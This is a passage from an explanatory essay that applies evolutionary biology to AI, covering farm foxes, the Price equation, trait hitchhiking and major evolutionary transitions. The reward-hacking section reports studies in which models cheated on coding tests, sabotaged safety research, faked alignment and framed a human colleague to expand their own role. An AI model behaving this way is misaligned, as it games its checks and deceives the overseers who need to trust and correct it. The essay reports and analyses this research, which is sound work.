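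That conclusion is stronger than the Rio text, which mentions only cost-effective measures. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm caution can do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID caused many more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a weaker principle may be justified when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

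The disagreement matters little for whether to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, since Boudry supports such a ban. It matters more for the broader demand, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that people keep complete and centralised control over AI's reproduction. Applied strictly, that would seem to rule out the open models that thousands of people now download, modify and publish. Such control would sacrifice far more than the ban, so the case for it depends heavily on how likely and how severe feral evolution would be.

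The PNAS paper also asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry called this overblown, arguing that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated the routes more strictly.

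Boudry doubts that even feral AI would end the world. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But these are also evolutionary patterns, and they depend on conditions that might not hold for AI. Most computer viruses hardly vary, as he and Friederich observed, so we can learn little from them about programs that evolve. Parasites usually spare their host population because they can't reproduce without it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes a different relationship, in which AI and people compete for the same resources. Competitors sometimes drive each other extinct, and Boudry acknowledges that our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals. Whether feral AI would be more like a parasite or a competitor would depend partly on whether it still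 needed people to run power stations and build computers.

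## Whether selecting for one trait brings unwanted traits with it

People can control which animals or AI systems multiply and still get traits they never chose. Darwin warned that a breeder who kept selecting for one peculiarity would "almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Biologists call this a *correlated response*, in which a trait becomes more common only because it accompanies another that people are selecting for. If AI training works the same way, even fully domesticated AI could acquire habits that its developers would have rejected.

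Correlated responses have two main genetic causes. *Linkage* is the tendency of organisms to inherit neighbouring genes on a chromosome together. *Pleiotropy* means that a single genetic change has several seemingly unrelated effects. The difference matters to a breeder because reshuffling genes can eventually separate linked traits, but not the effects of a single pleiotropic change.

### The Price equation with four variants

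The Price equation, used earlier to show how biased inheritance can cancel selection, also measures correlated responses, which are changes in one trait caused by selection on another. Its first term is $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, where $z$ is the trait's value and $w$ is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Its second term is the average difference in $z$ between offspring and their parents, weighted by $w$.

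Suppose that four equally common variants leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring, and only the last two carry the trait. Dividing by the average of 2 offspring gives $w$ values of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The value of $z$ is 1 for carriers and 0 for the others, so the average of $w$ times $z$ is $(0+0+1+2)/4 = 0.75$. The average of $w$ is always 1 and the average of $z$ is 0.5, so the covariance is $0.75 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If offspring are just like their parents, the second term is zero and the trait's share rises from 50% to 75%. This matches a direct count, since six of the eight offspring are carriers.

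This calculation does not depend on why the carriers did better. The trait may have helped them, or it may be a harmless white patch on animals that were fitter for some other reason. With the same numbers of offspring as before, the trait's share would reach 91% a generation later. Imperfect inheritance would slow the increase. If a fifth of the carriers' offspring lost the trait, the second term would be −0.15 and the share would rise only to 60%.

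Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, since someone has to count the offspring first. Its selection term also includes luck unless $w$ stands for expected rather than actual offspring, because a few carriers of a trait may have had more offspring by chance. This problem is serious for the most famous example of a correlated response.

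### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. In the usual account, ten generations of selection turned wild foxes into animals that craved human attention and also had floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur. Because other domesticated mammals have some of these features, many biologists took the experiment as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a package of traits that comes with tameness. One explanation is pleiotropy (one gene affecting several traits) in the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that contribute to nearly all the body parts involved.

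The foxes weren't wild, however. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. The farmers selected for coat colour and had reason to prefer calm animals, because experts of the time linked docility with fertility. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. White patches and ears that were slow to stand up had appeared on the island long before Belyaev's experiment, so his selection can't have created them.

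Selection for tameness could still have made these traits more common. Lord and colleagues collected figures showing that 12% of the selected foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% of unselected foxes for each trait. Slow-rising ears, the feature people tend to remember, occurred in 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of the others. Even the larger differences may be due to genetic drift, since both groups descended from few founders. A better test would be whether the tamest foxes within the selected group were also the most likely to have white patches or curled tails, but Lord and colleagues found no data on this.

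Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the fox experiment from the start, disputed the criticism in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but call the critics' criteria too restrictive. They would count as part of the syndrome any change that most domesticated animals share, such as a smaller brain, whatever caused it. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons behind such claims are unsound. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to be feral descendants of early domestic horses.

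Later measurements of fox skulls support the critics, though the samples were small. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that wild foxes differed more from both groups of farm foxes than the two farm groups did from each other. Much of the change in the skull therefore seems to have happened before 1959. But *The domestication of the larynx* cites an experiment in which selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed their physiology and brain chemistry.

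The fox experiment is still good evidence that selection can change behaviour within a few generations, at least when the population already varies, but it is poor evidence that selection brings a fixed set of side effects. Even if it did, and the neural crest explained why, that explanation would not extend to AI, which does not develop from an embryo. The traits that accompany a selected trait in AI models have to be measured in those models.

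### Sycophancy in a model rewarded for correct answers

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tests whether selecting for one trait brings others with it in small language models. The paper retells the fox story in its older form, but its experiments don't depend on that story. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the version used here, the model gives several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

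To apply the Price equation, they treat every pair of a question and an answer as a member of a population. Its fitness $\omega$ is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If $s$ measures how much of a trait the pair shows and $T$ is the average of $s$, then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s) + E(\omega\,\Delta s)$$

For traits visible in the text, the second term is zero, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model gives it. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common.

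The first test of the idea used a simple table of 8,192 question-and-answer pairs. Each pair had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was more common among poor ones.

The main experiment tested sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to go along with whatever a user suggests. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained other models with no hints. They ran each condition three times.

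Afterwards, every model answered 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and the test measured how far its answers moved with the hint. Models whose training hints had been right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time did not, and neither did those trained without hints. The Price equation accounted for the measured changes to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always copying the hint.

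That close match does not test the theory, because the equation is true by definition and a mismatch would have revealed only a sampling error. The informative result is that a reward with no mistakes in it produced models that adopt other people's mistakes.

It is less clear whether "hitchhiking" is the right word. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sum gains by copying hints that are right more often than that. Copying therefore helped earn the reward, whereas a white patch doesn't help a fox get selected for tameness. Soubki and colleagues' example from nature, the widowbird's long tail, has the same weakness. They say that the tail accompanies fitness without causing it, yet they also cite an experiment in which males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success. Their definition covers both traits that help an individual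 get selected and traits that merely accompany those, but the two need different remedies. Making the hints less reliable removes the incentive to copy them, but there is no such incentive to remove when a trait merely accompanies another.

### Traits inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it learned to solve word problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of components. Before training, five features tended to be active in correct answers, five in wrong ones, and five were almost unrelated to correctness. Over 20 training steps, the first group generally strengthened and the second generally weakened. Most of this change happened within about five steps, although the model's accuracy continued to improve.

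In these runs the researchers had frozen the layers in which they measured the features. When they let every layer change, the second term of the equation, which measures changes in how the model represents the same text, became important for the five features that went with correct answers. It was 55% as large as the total change on average for those features, but only 2% for the five that went with wrong answers. The two terms can also conflict. In the first three steps of one run, selection raised one feature by about 0.10, while changes in how the model represented the same text lowered it by 0.15. Someone who saw only the net decline would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

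Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. Calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after a training step, so they can explain a change but not forecast it. Forecasting would require a further theory of how the covariances develop. They also didn't establish what the 15 features mean, and they tested no remedy, though they suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. Such a penalty would work only on traits that developers had thought of and could detect, the same limit that Müller and colleagues saw in testing.

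### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A more alarming side effect comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model that should write a working program might instead make the test software stop before it checks anything. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks, taken from the company's own pipeline, that could be cheated this way. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in settings unrelated to coding, sabotaging safety research and faking agreement with its training. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

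Earlier evidence was weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models trained to reward hack showed more deception and sabotage in tests, but scored 0% for misalignment on the main test.

Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, studied four open models. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant at a firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague. One of the worst models did so in 65% of trials but scored no higher than 5.5% on three other tests.

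Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no such effect. Their two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to cheat habitually, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but both scored about zero on the misalignment tests that MacDiarmid's team had used. The result was the same when the researchers told one of the models during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model.

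This could be because Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered the tricks for themselves, while the other teams had described them in prompts or specially written documents. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks also required many different tricks, so the models may have learned a collection of techniques instead of a general character. The models are probably not immune to misalignment, because both became misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples. Many other models do seem immune to that kind of training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning on bad examples produced consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping the training earlier often avoided it.

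These side effects resemble pleiotropy more than linkage. Nobody rewarded the models for framing colleagues, and the coding exercises gave them no chance to do it. But the same weights produce a model's code and its emails, so a change that makes the model more likely to cheat on code can also affect what it writes in emails.

When MacDiarmid's team added a sentence to the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not go on to misbehave more widely. This suggests that the connection between cheating and wider misbehavior depends on how the model interprets cheating. Jose and Stastny reproduced the result, though they note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their own models.

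Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson in advance by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking positively. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking positively, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned (scoring 0.37 to 0.55) than models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). When the documents instead linked reward hacking to specific ethical views previously unconnected to it, the cheating models adopted those views. Developers can therefore create a correlated trait on purpose but may fail to remove one. Asking the model about its beliefs would not have revealed this failure.

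### Contraception as a precedent

Natural selection favoured traits that led people to leave more descendants, including a desire for sex. People now satisfy that desire while using contraception. Many writers on AI argue that if selection for reproduction produced people who want something else, training an AI to do what its developers want will also produce an AI that wants something else.

In evolution, selection for one trait can also strengthen another trait correlated with it, which is called a correlated response, and circumstances can later separate the two. Desire for sex was correlated with having children, so selection strengthened it, and contraception later separated them. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiment, copying hints was correlated with being right during training, and the models kept copying when every hint was wrong.

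*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, raises several objections. The most familiar is that evolution is not a person and has no goal that people could fail to share. This is true, but the argument can refer instead to the criterion that determined which variants spread, as the essay allows, and compare that with the score that an AI's training improves.

The essay also criticises a claim it finds in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that genes have the "goal" of making as many copies of a molecule as possible. An animal could easily multiply its DNA by keeping spare copies in every cell, but that would not help it leave more offspring. Selection spreads inherited traits, and most people want there to be future people like themselves, so by this standard they are not so far from what selection favoured. A reader replied that people have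 far more children than chance would produce, though far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as success or failure is a matter of interpretation, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

The strongest objection is that evolution and training shape different things. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome only influences how a brain grows and learns. It could hardly specify in advance a concept as abstract as reproductive success for every environment a child might meet. AI training, however, adjusts the network that does the thinking, so the fact that genomes failed to install an abstract goal is weak evidence that training will fail to. Another reader suggested that learning within a person's lifetime, guided by the brain's reward system, would be a closer comparison and leads to different conclusions.

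More direct training doesn't remove the problem, however. Soubki and colleagues adjusted their models' weights directly and rewarded only correct answers, yet some of the models still learned to trust bad advice. Controlling what a model does in training doesn't guarantee what it will do when circumstances change. But the researchers could compare training conditions, which nobody could do for human evolution, and they found that training with unreliable hints prevented the habit.

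### A proof or a warning?

The argument doesn't prove its conclusion, because it predicts what AI will be like from a single precedent, and evolution differs from training in ways that matter. The essay compares this to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars when reports from that war are available. Twenty years ago there was little other evidence. Researchers can now train models and observe how they behave, and studies of reward hacking show that the results vary with the model, the prompt and the training data. Those results are also mostly about habits. A model can copy a wrong hint without having a goal of its own, so the results don't establish the stronger claim that training will produce unintended goals.

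The essay accepts a much weaker conclusion, that selecting by some criterion can produce a being whose goals differ from that criterion. Humans are one example, which is enough to show that this is possible. A third reader pointed out that the underlying worry doesn't depend on evolution. A good score in training doesn't show how the system achieved it, so people can't safely infer how the system will behave in new situations without studying it further.

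The precedent's only remaining use is as a warning. According to the essay, even this use is doubtful, because a vivid comparison can make people feel they understand AI when they don't. The risk is smaller if the comparison leads to an experiment. A developer could list what accompanied the reward during training, then build cases in which those things and the reward no longer occur together, as Soubki and colleagues did by giving each test question two wrong hints.

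## Major evolutionary transitions and the claim that evolution has a direction

The examples of foxes and contraception each concern a single trait. Some writers instead take the whole history of life as their precedent and argue that AI is its next step. Most of them draw on *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight events that changed how evolution works. In each of these *major transitions*, either independent units began to reproduce as one, or organisms began to pass on information in a new way.

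| Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Free self-copying molecules | Molecules enclosed in compartments | New individual |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes | New individual |
| RNA as both gene and catalyst | DNA genes and protein catalysts | New inheritance |
| Simple cells | Complex cells with a nucleus | New individual |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | New inheritance |
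| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | New individual |
| Solitary animals | Colonies, such as those of ants | New individual |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | New inheritance |

### Two microbes in one cell

The cells of all animals, plants and fungi descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that began roughly two billion years ago. Before then, each microbe fed itself and reproduced independently. The bacterium's descendants are now *mitochondria*, which supply the cell with usable energy. They still divide, but only inside cells, and they are passed on only when the cell reproduces. Whole cells vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so the cell meets Lewontin's conditions as a unit. Biologists call such a unit an *evolutionary individual*.

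Living in the same cell didn't end the conflict between the partners. A mitochondrion that copies itself unusually fast can crowd out the others, even if it supplies less energy. Suppose that a selfish type takes over every cell it enters and cuts its carriers' offspring by a fraction $s$. In a population of stable size, a healthy couple leaves two surviving children on average. If children inherited mitochondria from both parents, a rare carrier with a healthy partner would pass the selfish type to all of their children, so the number of carriers would change each generation by a factor of

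$$2(1-s)$$

If children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, male carriers pass on none, and the selfish type's growth factor is $1-s$. With $s = 0.3$, the selfish type grows by 40% per generation when both parents transmit it and shrinks by 30% when only mothers do.

Most animals and plants do inherit mitochondria from one parent, usually the mother. Most of the bacterium's genes have also moved to the nucleus. Human mitochondria keep only 37, so they can't live outside the cell and have few genes left that can evolve. Even so, some conflict remains. In many plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which would not carry the mitochondria to the next generation anyway.

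Chromosomes limit conflict between genes in a simpler way. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, genes on the same chromosome are copied at the same time, which gives them less opportunity to compete. In both cases, the parts came to cooperate because reproducing at each other's expense had become difficult or impossible.

### Wright's long trend

The journalist Robert Wright sees AI as the culmination of a trend that began with the first living things. In *The God Test*, Wright (2026) calls AI's arrival a major threshold in the history of the planet and describes that history as a story nearing its climax. According to Scialabba (2026), Wright argued in his earlier book *Nonzero* (1999) that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that complexity favours cooperation.

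The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that telephones, radio and other technology were joining human minds into a planetary mind, the "noosphere". Wright expects AI systems to become some of its neurons. He thinks such a global brain could protect human interests or go catastrophically wrong, depending on how people build it.

Evolution could have a direction without anyone having intended it, so the evidence for direction should be assessed separately from claims about purpose. According to the notes to an interview on Wright's website Nonzero, he sees a direction in biological and cultural evolution, but not necessarily a purpose. He is open to purpose too, and Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain* (2026) calls this possibly the most contentious part of the book.

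Wright draws some of his evidence from AI itself, describing the training of a language model as a kind of natural selection that compresses large stretches of human evolution into a few months. But training normally adjusts a single network, not a population of networks that leave different numbers of offspring, and the training algorithm calculates which changes will reduce the error instead of relying on random mutations. Training can still produce structures that resemble those in brains, as Solé and Seoane reported for vision, but a shared task is enough to explain the resemblance, without assuming that AI is part of the history of life.

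The planet would also have only one global brain, with no rivals or offspring, so natural selection could not improve it as it improved the complex cell. Biologists raised the same objection in the early 1980s to the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as something like a living organism. People might still design a global brain well, but then its success would depend on their design and not on a trend going back to the first cells. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, makes the converse point that people and AI could evolve as a unit and still need further organisation to think as one.

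### Agüera y Arcas and symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose team produced self-copying programs from random code, expects people and AI to become partners. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that evolution produces complexity largely through *symbiogenesis*, the merging of separate living things, which is how the complex cell arose. On this view, complexity tends to increase because each merger creates a larger unit that can merge again. He counts the union of people with their machines as the latest example, since modern populations depend on machines for food and people are needed to make the machines.

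The mutual dependence is real, but people and wheat also depend on each other, and nobody counts a farmer and his wheat as one individual. They reproduce separately, and the farmer's children may grow another crop or leave farming.

His team's soup experiments give the theory little support, since Knierim and colleagues found that self-copiers could appear in such soups with almost no merging. Merging was clearly essential to the evolution of the complex cell, but it is much less certain that merging is the main cause of complexity in general. Even if there were a general tendency to merge, we could not use it to predict which partners will merge.

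### Rainey's recipe for a new individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that people and personal AI devices could start to evolve as units. For this to happen, their interactions would have to affect how many children people have, and children would have to inherit those interactions.

AI could be inherited without entering human DNA. For example, a law could require everyone to carry an AI device and require parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would then resemble their parents in their AI as well as in their genes, and selection would act on the combination of person and AI.

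Rainey calls such outside arrangements *scaffolding*. His example is microbes that form mats around reeds in a pond. The reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat dies, cells from another colonise its reed. The mats vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, although the cells have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group. A long-lived mat has more chances to found new ones, so selection can begin to favour cells that make their mat last.

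A laboratory experiment in the same paper tested whether scaffolding can overcome competition between the parts. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours survived when they chose the yellowest communities.

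However, the experimenters had to keep choosing. Rainey expects partners to eventually evolve ways of staying together without outside help. Mathematical models of such communities have produced this result, but the colour experiment did not show it.

Today's conditions fall well short of Rainey's recipe.

| Condition | How far it holds today |
|---|---|
| Pairs of people and AI differ | Partly. People use AI differently, but millions share the same few models |
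| The differences affect how many children people have | Plausible. Rainey mentions health and the choice of partner, but gives no measured effect |
| Children inherit their parents' AI | In fragments, such as handed-down phones and shared subscriptions |
| A law or custom secures that inheritance | No |

Software updates make the inheritance condition especially hard to meet. If each yearly update erased only a tenth of the remaining difference between two families' AI systems, 94% of the original difference would be gone after 27 years, about one human generation. Selection on the pairs would then have almost no inherited variation to act on.

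Rainey calls these transitions "imminently realizable". That may be true of the scaffold, since a government could pass the law tomorrow, but the evolution would be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations take more than 900 years. Even if combining with AI gave people 10% more children, these combinations would take about 2,600 years to go from 1% of the population to 99%. People could become dependent on AI far sooner, but through habit and culture rather than biological evolution.

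Rainey considers the objection that the same argument would apply to hammers, which also extend human abilities and improve through use. He answers that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so AI and user could adapt to each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect people to depend more closely on AI than on hammers, but the inheritance is still missing.

### From a global system to inherited tools

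In 2025 Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg described a different arrangement in PNAS. They open by imagining an AI system spread through the world's institutions that coordinates people but doesn't copy itself (reproduced in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) explains that, under their proposal, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would become the centre of information.

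The institute's list of early signs includes AI's influence on people's choice of partner, feedback between users and models, and reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These signs show dependence, but they would look the same whether or not people and AI were on the way to reproducing together. Bownds also points to competition between cultures that combine with AI in different ways. Those cultures would be the rivals that a single global brain lacks, but Rainey argued in 2023 that human societies don't leave offspring societies as beehives do. He compared one society expanding at another's expense to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

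Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, resolves much of this difficulty by separating three routes. On the first, Rainey now describes the global system of the 2025 article as changing the conditions of human evolution without producing a composite that reproduces. This system could act as a scaffold but would not by itself create a new individual. On the second, AI systems that copy themselves evolve independently and then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did. On the third, parents pass AI on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal.

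The paper's main idea is that a new individual can include a part that began as something a lineage produced. Rainey calls this an *autogenic transition*. Most accounts of transitions start with separate organisms, so they may leave out a tool that gradually becomes part of its maker's system of inheritance.

Transmissible cancers show that something produced inside an organism can start a lineage of its own. One such cancer spreads between dogs, and others spread between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. Each began as an animal's own cells and now evolves separately as a parasite. In experiments with microbes, by contrast, mutant cells that exploited a group could, under the right conditions, become its reproductive part, founding new groups.

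These examples show that an autogenic transition is possible, but the cancers and mutant microbes were living cells that could already divide, whereas a language model can't multiply unless people or software copy it. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper doesn't predict a transition and only sets out how to recognise one.

Rainey's most practical example is a business. Companies compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy it to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble the old one. This could happen within months, because it wouldn't require raising a new generation of people. But the staff would be replaceable, unlike mitochondria. Selection would favour companies whose AI used people effectively,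 whether or not those people benefited.

A merger wouldn't guarantee people a leading role either. The archaeon's side became the cell's control centre, while the bacterium became a specialised energy supplier. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI. But Hochberg told the institute that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more stable forms of organisation emerged. That stability belongs to the whole, though, and people are entitled to care about what happens to the parts.

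### A list that mixes different events

The eight major transitions include different kinds of event. The complex cell formed when two organisms merged, while language gave people another way to inherit information without merging any organisms. Forecasts based on the transitions assume that all eight are the same kind of event, but a series that contains both kinds doesn't indicate which kind comes next.

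*Transitions in cognitive evolution* replies that the events on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list all altered inheritance or organisation in ways that changed what could evolve afterwards. Chromosomes, for example, allowed networks of genes to develop. This gives the list a sensible theme, but it is hard to use for forecasting because people can judge what an event made possible only long after it has happened.

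Biologists also compiled the list with hindsight and have since changed it. In 2015 Szathmáry stopped counting sex as a separate transition and added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. Researchers disagree even more about when humans went through a transition, or whether they have yet. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that tribes with distinct cultures became a kind of higher organism more than 500,000 and possibly as many as two million years ago. Rainey places the human transition in the future. The list is a poor guide to the next transition if specialists can't agree whether the latest one has happened.

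The biologist Daniel McShea doubted in 2023 that human societies had become individuals. When organisms become parts of a larger one, they usually lose parts of their own, as mitochondria lost genes, and their specialisation becomes hard to reverse. People show little sign of either change. An accountant can retrain as a nurse, and her children are born able to learn either job. The same test could be applied to AI. Someone who forgets how to navigate because a phone does it has become dependent, but can relearn the skill and does not pass the loss on to the next generation.

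### Complexity without a drive

Wright's longer trend doesn't depend on the list. The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. A review in The New Republic nevertheless calls the idea that evolution has a direction "nonsense", because bacteria, algae and worms still flourish and many complex creatures have died out.

Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how complexity could rise without anything favouring it. Life began about as simple as life can be, so it had room to become more complex but hardly any to become simpler. Random changes in both directions would then spread lineages away from the starting point. McShea calls this a *passive* trend, as opposed to a *driven* one, where increases are more likely than decreases across the whole range of complexity.

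Suppose that every lineage starts at the simplest possible level and moves one step up or down at random, except that it can only go up from the bottom. After $t$ steps, its average height is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2t}{\pi}}$$

After 100 steps, the average complexity is 8, and the most complex of 1,000 lineages has typically reached about 34. About half the lineages are still within six steps of the bottom. After 10,000 steps, the average is 80 and the maximum is about 340. Both have risen tenfold, although no lineage tended to rise except at the very bottom.

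The survival of bacteria fits this model, but would also fit a driven trend that affected only some lineages. A better test is to look at lineages well above the minimum complexity, which could become either simpler or more complex. McShea compared the backbones of ancestral mammals with those of their descendants and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. This is evidence against a drive acting on all lineages, though backbones are only one feature and brains might have evolved differently.

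Wright could accept a passive trend and still say that the record for complexity keeps rising. But in the model, the record rises ever more slowly, taking four times as long to get twice as far, which is no basis for expecting a climax. To get acceleration, he needs a cause, and he has long favoured the arms race, in which predators and prey, or rival societies, push each other to improve.

Arms races do occur, and AI companies are in something like one. But a forecast based on that race rests on the competition between companies, which people can observe directly. The rise in AI capability is a driven trend, since thousands of engineers are paid to produce it. How long they will succeed does not depend on whether mammal backbones had a similar tendency.

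### Only successful histories have historians

Even an unbroken record of successful transitions could mislead us about how likely they were, because we wouldn't be here to study the record if one had failed. Suppose that intelligent observers can evolve only after six transitions. If each has a 90% chance of happening on a suitable planet, about 53% of such planets produce observers. If each has a 1% chance, only one in a trillion does. Observers in either case would find six successes out of six, so they couldn't use that record to work out how likely the transitions were.

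Some philosophers reply that our existence is itself evidence that these steps were more likely, because more observers would exist if they were. Others reject this reasoning, and the dispute remains open. A less controversial reply is that multicellular life evolved independently at least two dozen times, and insects alone formed complex colonies several times. Most of those events did not lead to us, so our existence can't explain why we see them. The objection is strongest for steps that seem to have happened only once, such as the complex cell and human language, and comparisons with AI use those steps most.

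The selection effect also applies only to past steps. We wouldn't be here unless every step leading to us had succeeded, but our existence doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

### Ordinary changes with the same signs

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to current trends in AI that resemble earlier transitions. Systems are growing larger and more complex, new methods are reorganising how they process information, and teams of AI agents make it less clear what counts as one system. Rob Brooks objects in Open Forum that ordinary evolution also produces such changes on a smaller scale, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

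A numerical example illustrates his objection. If a sign accompanied all eight transitions and also 800 ordinary changes, seeing it would be a reason to think a transition more likely than before, but the odds would still be 100 to 1 against. A useful sign would have to be rare outside transitions, and reproduction as a joint unit is the obvious candidate. Size and complexity are poor candidates, since whales are larger than their ancestors but no one lists them as a transition.

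Brooks doesn't rule out a transition. He thinks an entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as one, and so would a symbiosis in which people and machines evolved together.

### Merger or replacement?

Those two possibilities have very different consequences for people, but the list of transitions can't help us choose between them because it has precedents for both. Agüera y Arcas and Rainey use the complex cell, in which the partners merged. Müller and colleagues use the idea of a major transition to warn of a serious threat from uncontrolled AI evolution. They could cite the change from RNA to DNA, after which organisms with RNA genes disappeared, apart from some viruses, and RNA survived mainly in supporting roles. The list also has precedents for coexistence, because free-living bacteria never went away.

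What it lacks is information about how the partners reproduce. Let $v$ be the share of an AI system's new copies that pass from parents to children, while the rest spread in other ways. Suppose that a new variant of the system cuts its users' number of children by a fraction $c$, but gains extra copies through the other channels, equal to a fraction $b$ of the usual total. The variant spreads if

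$$b > vc$$

For mitochondria inherited only from mothers, $v$ is practically 1 and there are no other channels, so a variant that harms its hosts' reproduction dies out with them. If only 1% of an AI system's copies passed through families, a variant that halved its users' number of children would need to gain just over 0.5% through other channels to offset the loss. Today almost all copies come from companies and download sites, so the spread of AI systems hardly depends on their users' reproduction. Harmful AI still need not spread, because customers may avoid systems they know are bad for them, which would make $b$ negative. But this protection works only for harms they notice.

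A forecaster would also need to know whether people and AI could each survive without the other. If neither could, both would have an interest in keeping the partnership going, though not necessarily on equal terms. If AI could maintain and copy itself without people while people still depended on it, replacing them would become much easier. For now, AI depends on people more than they depend on it, since people lived without AI until recently and AI could not yet last without them.

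## What evidence would settle the question

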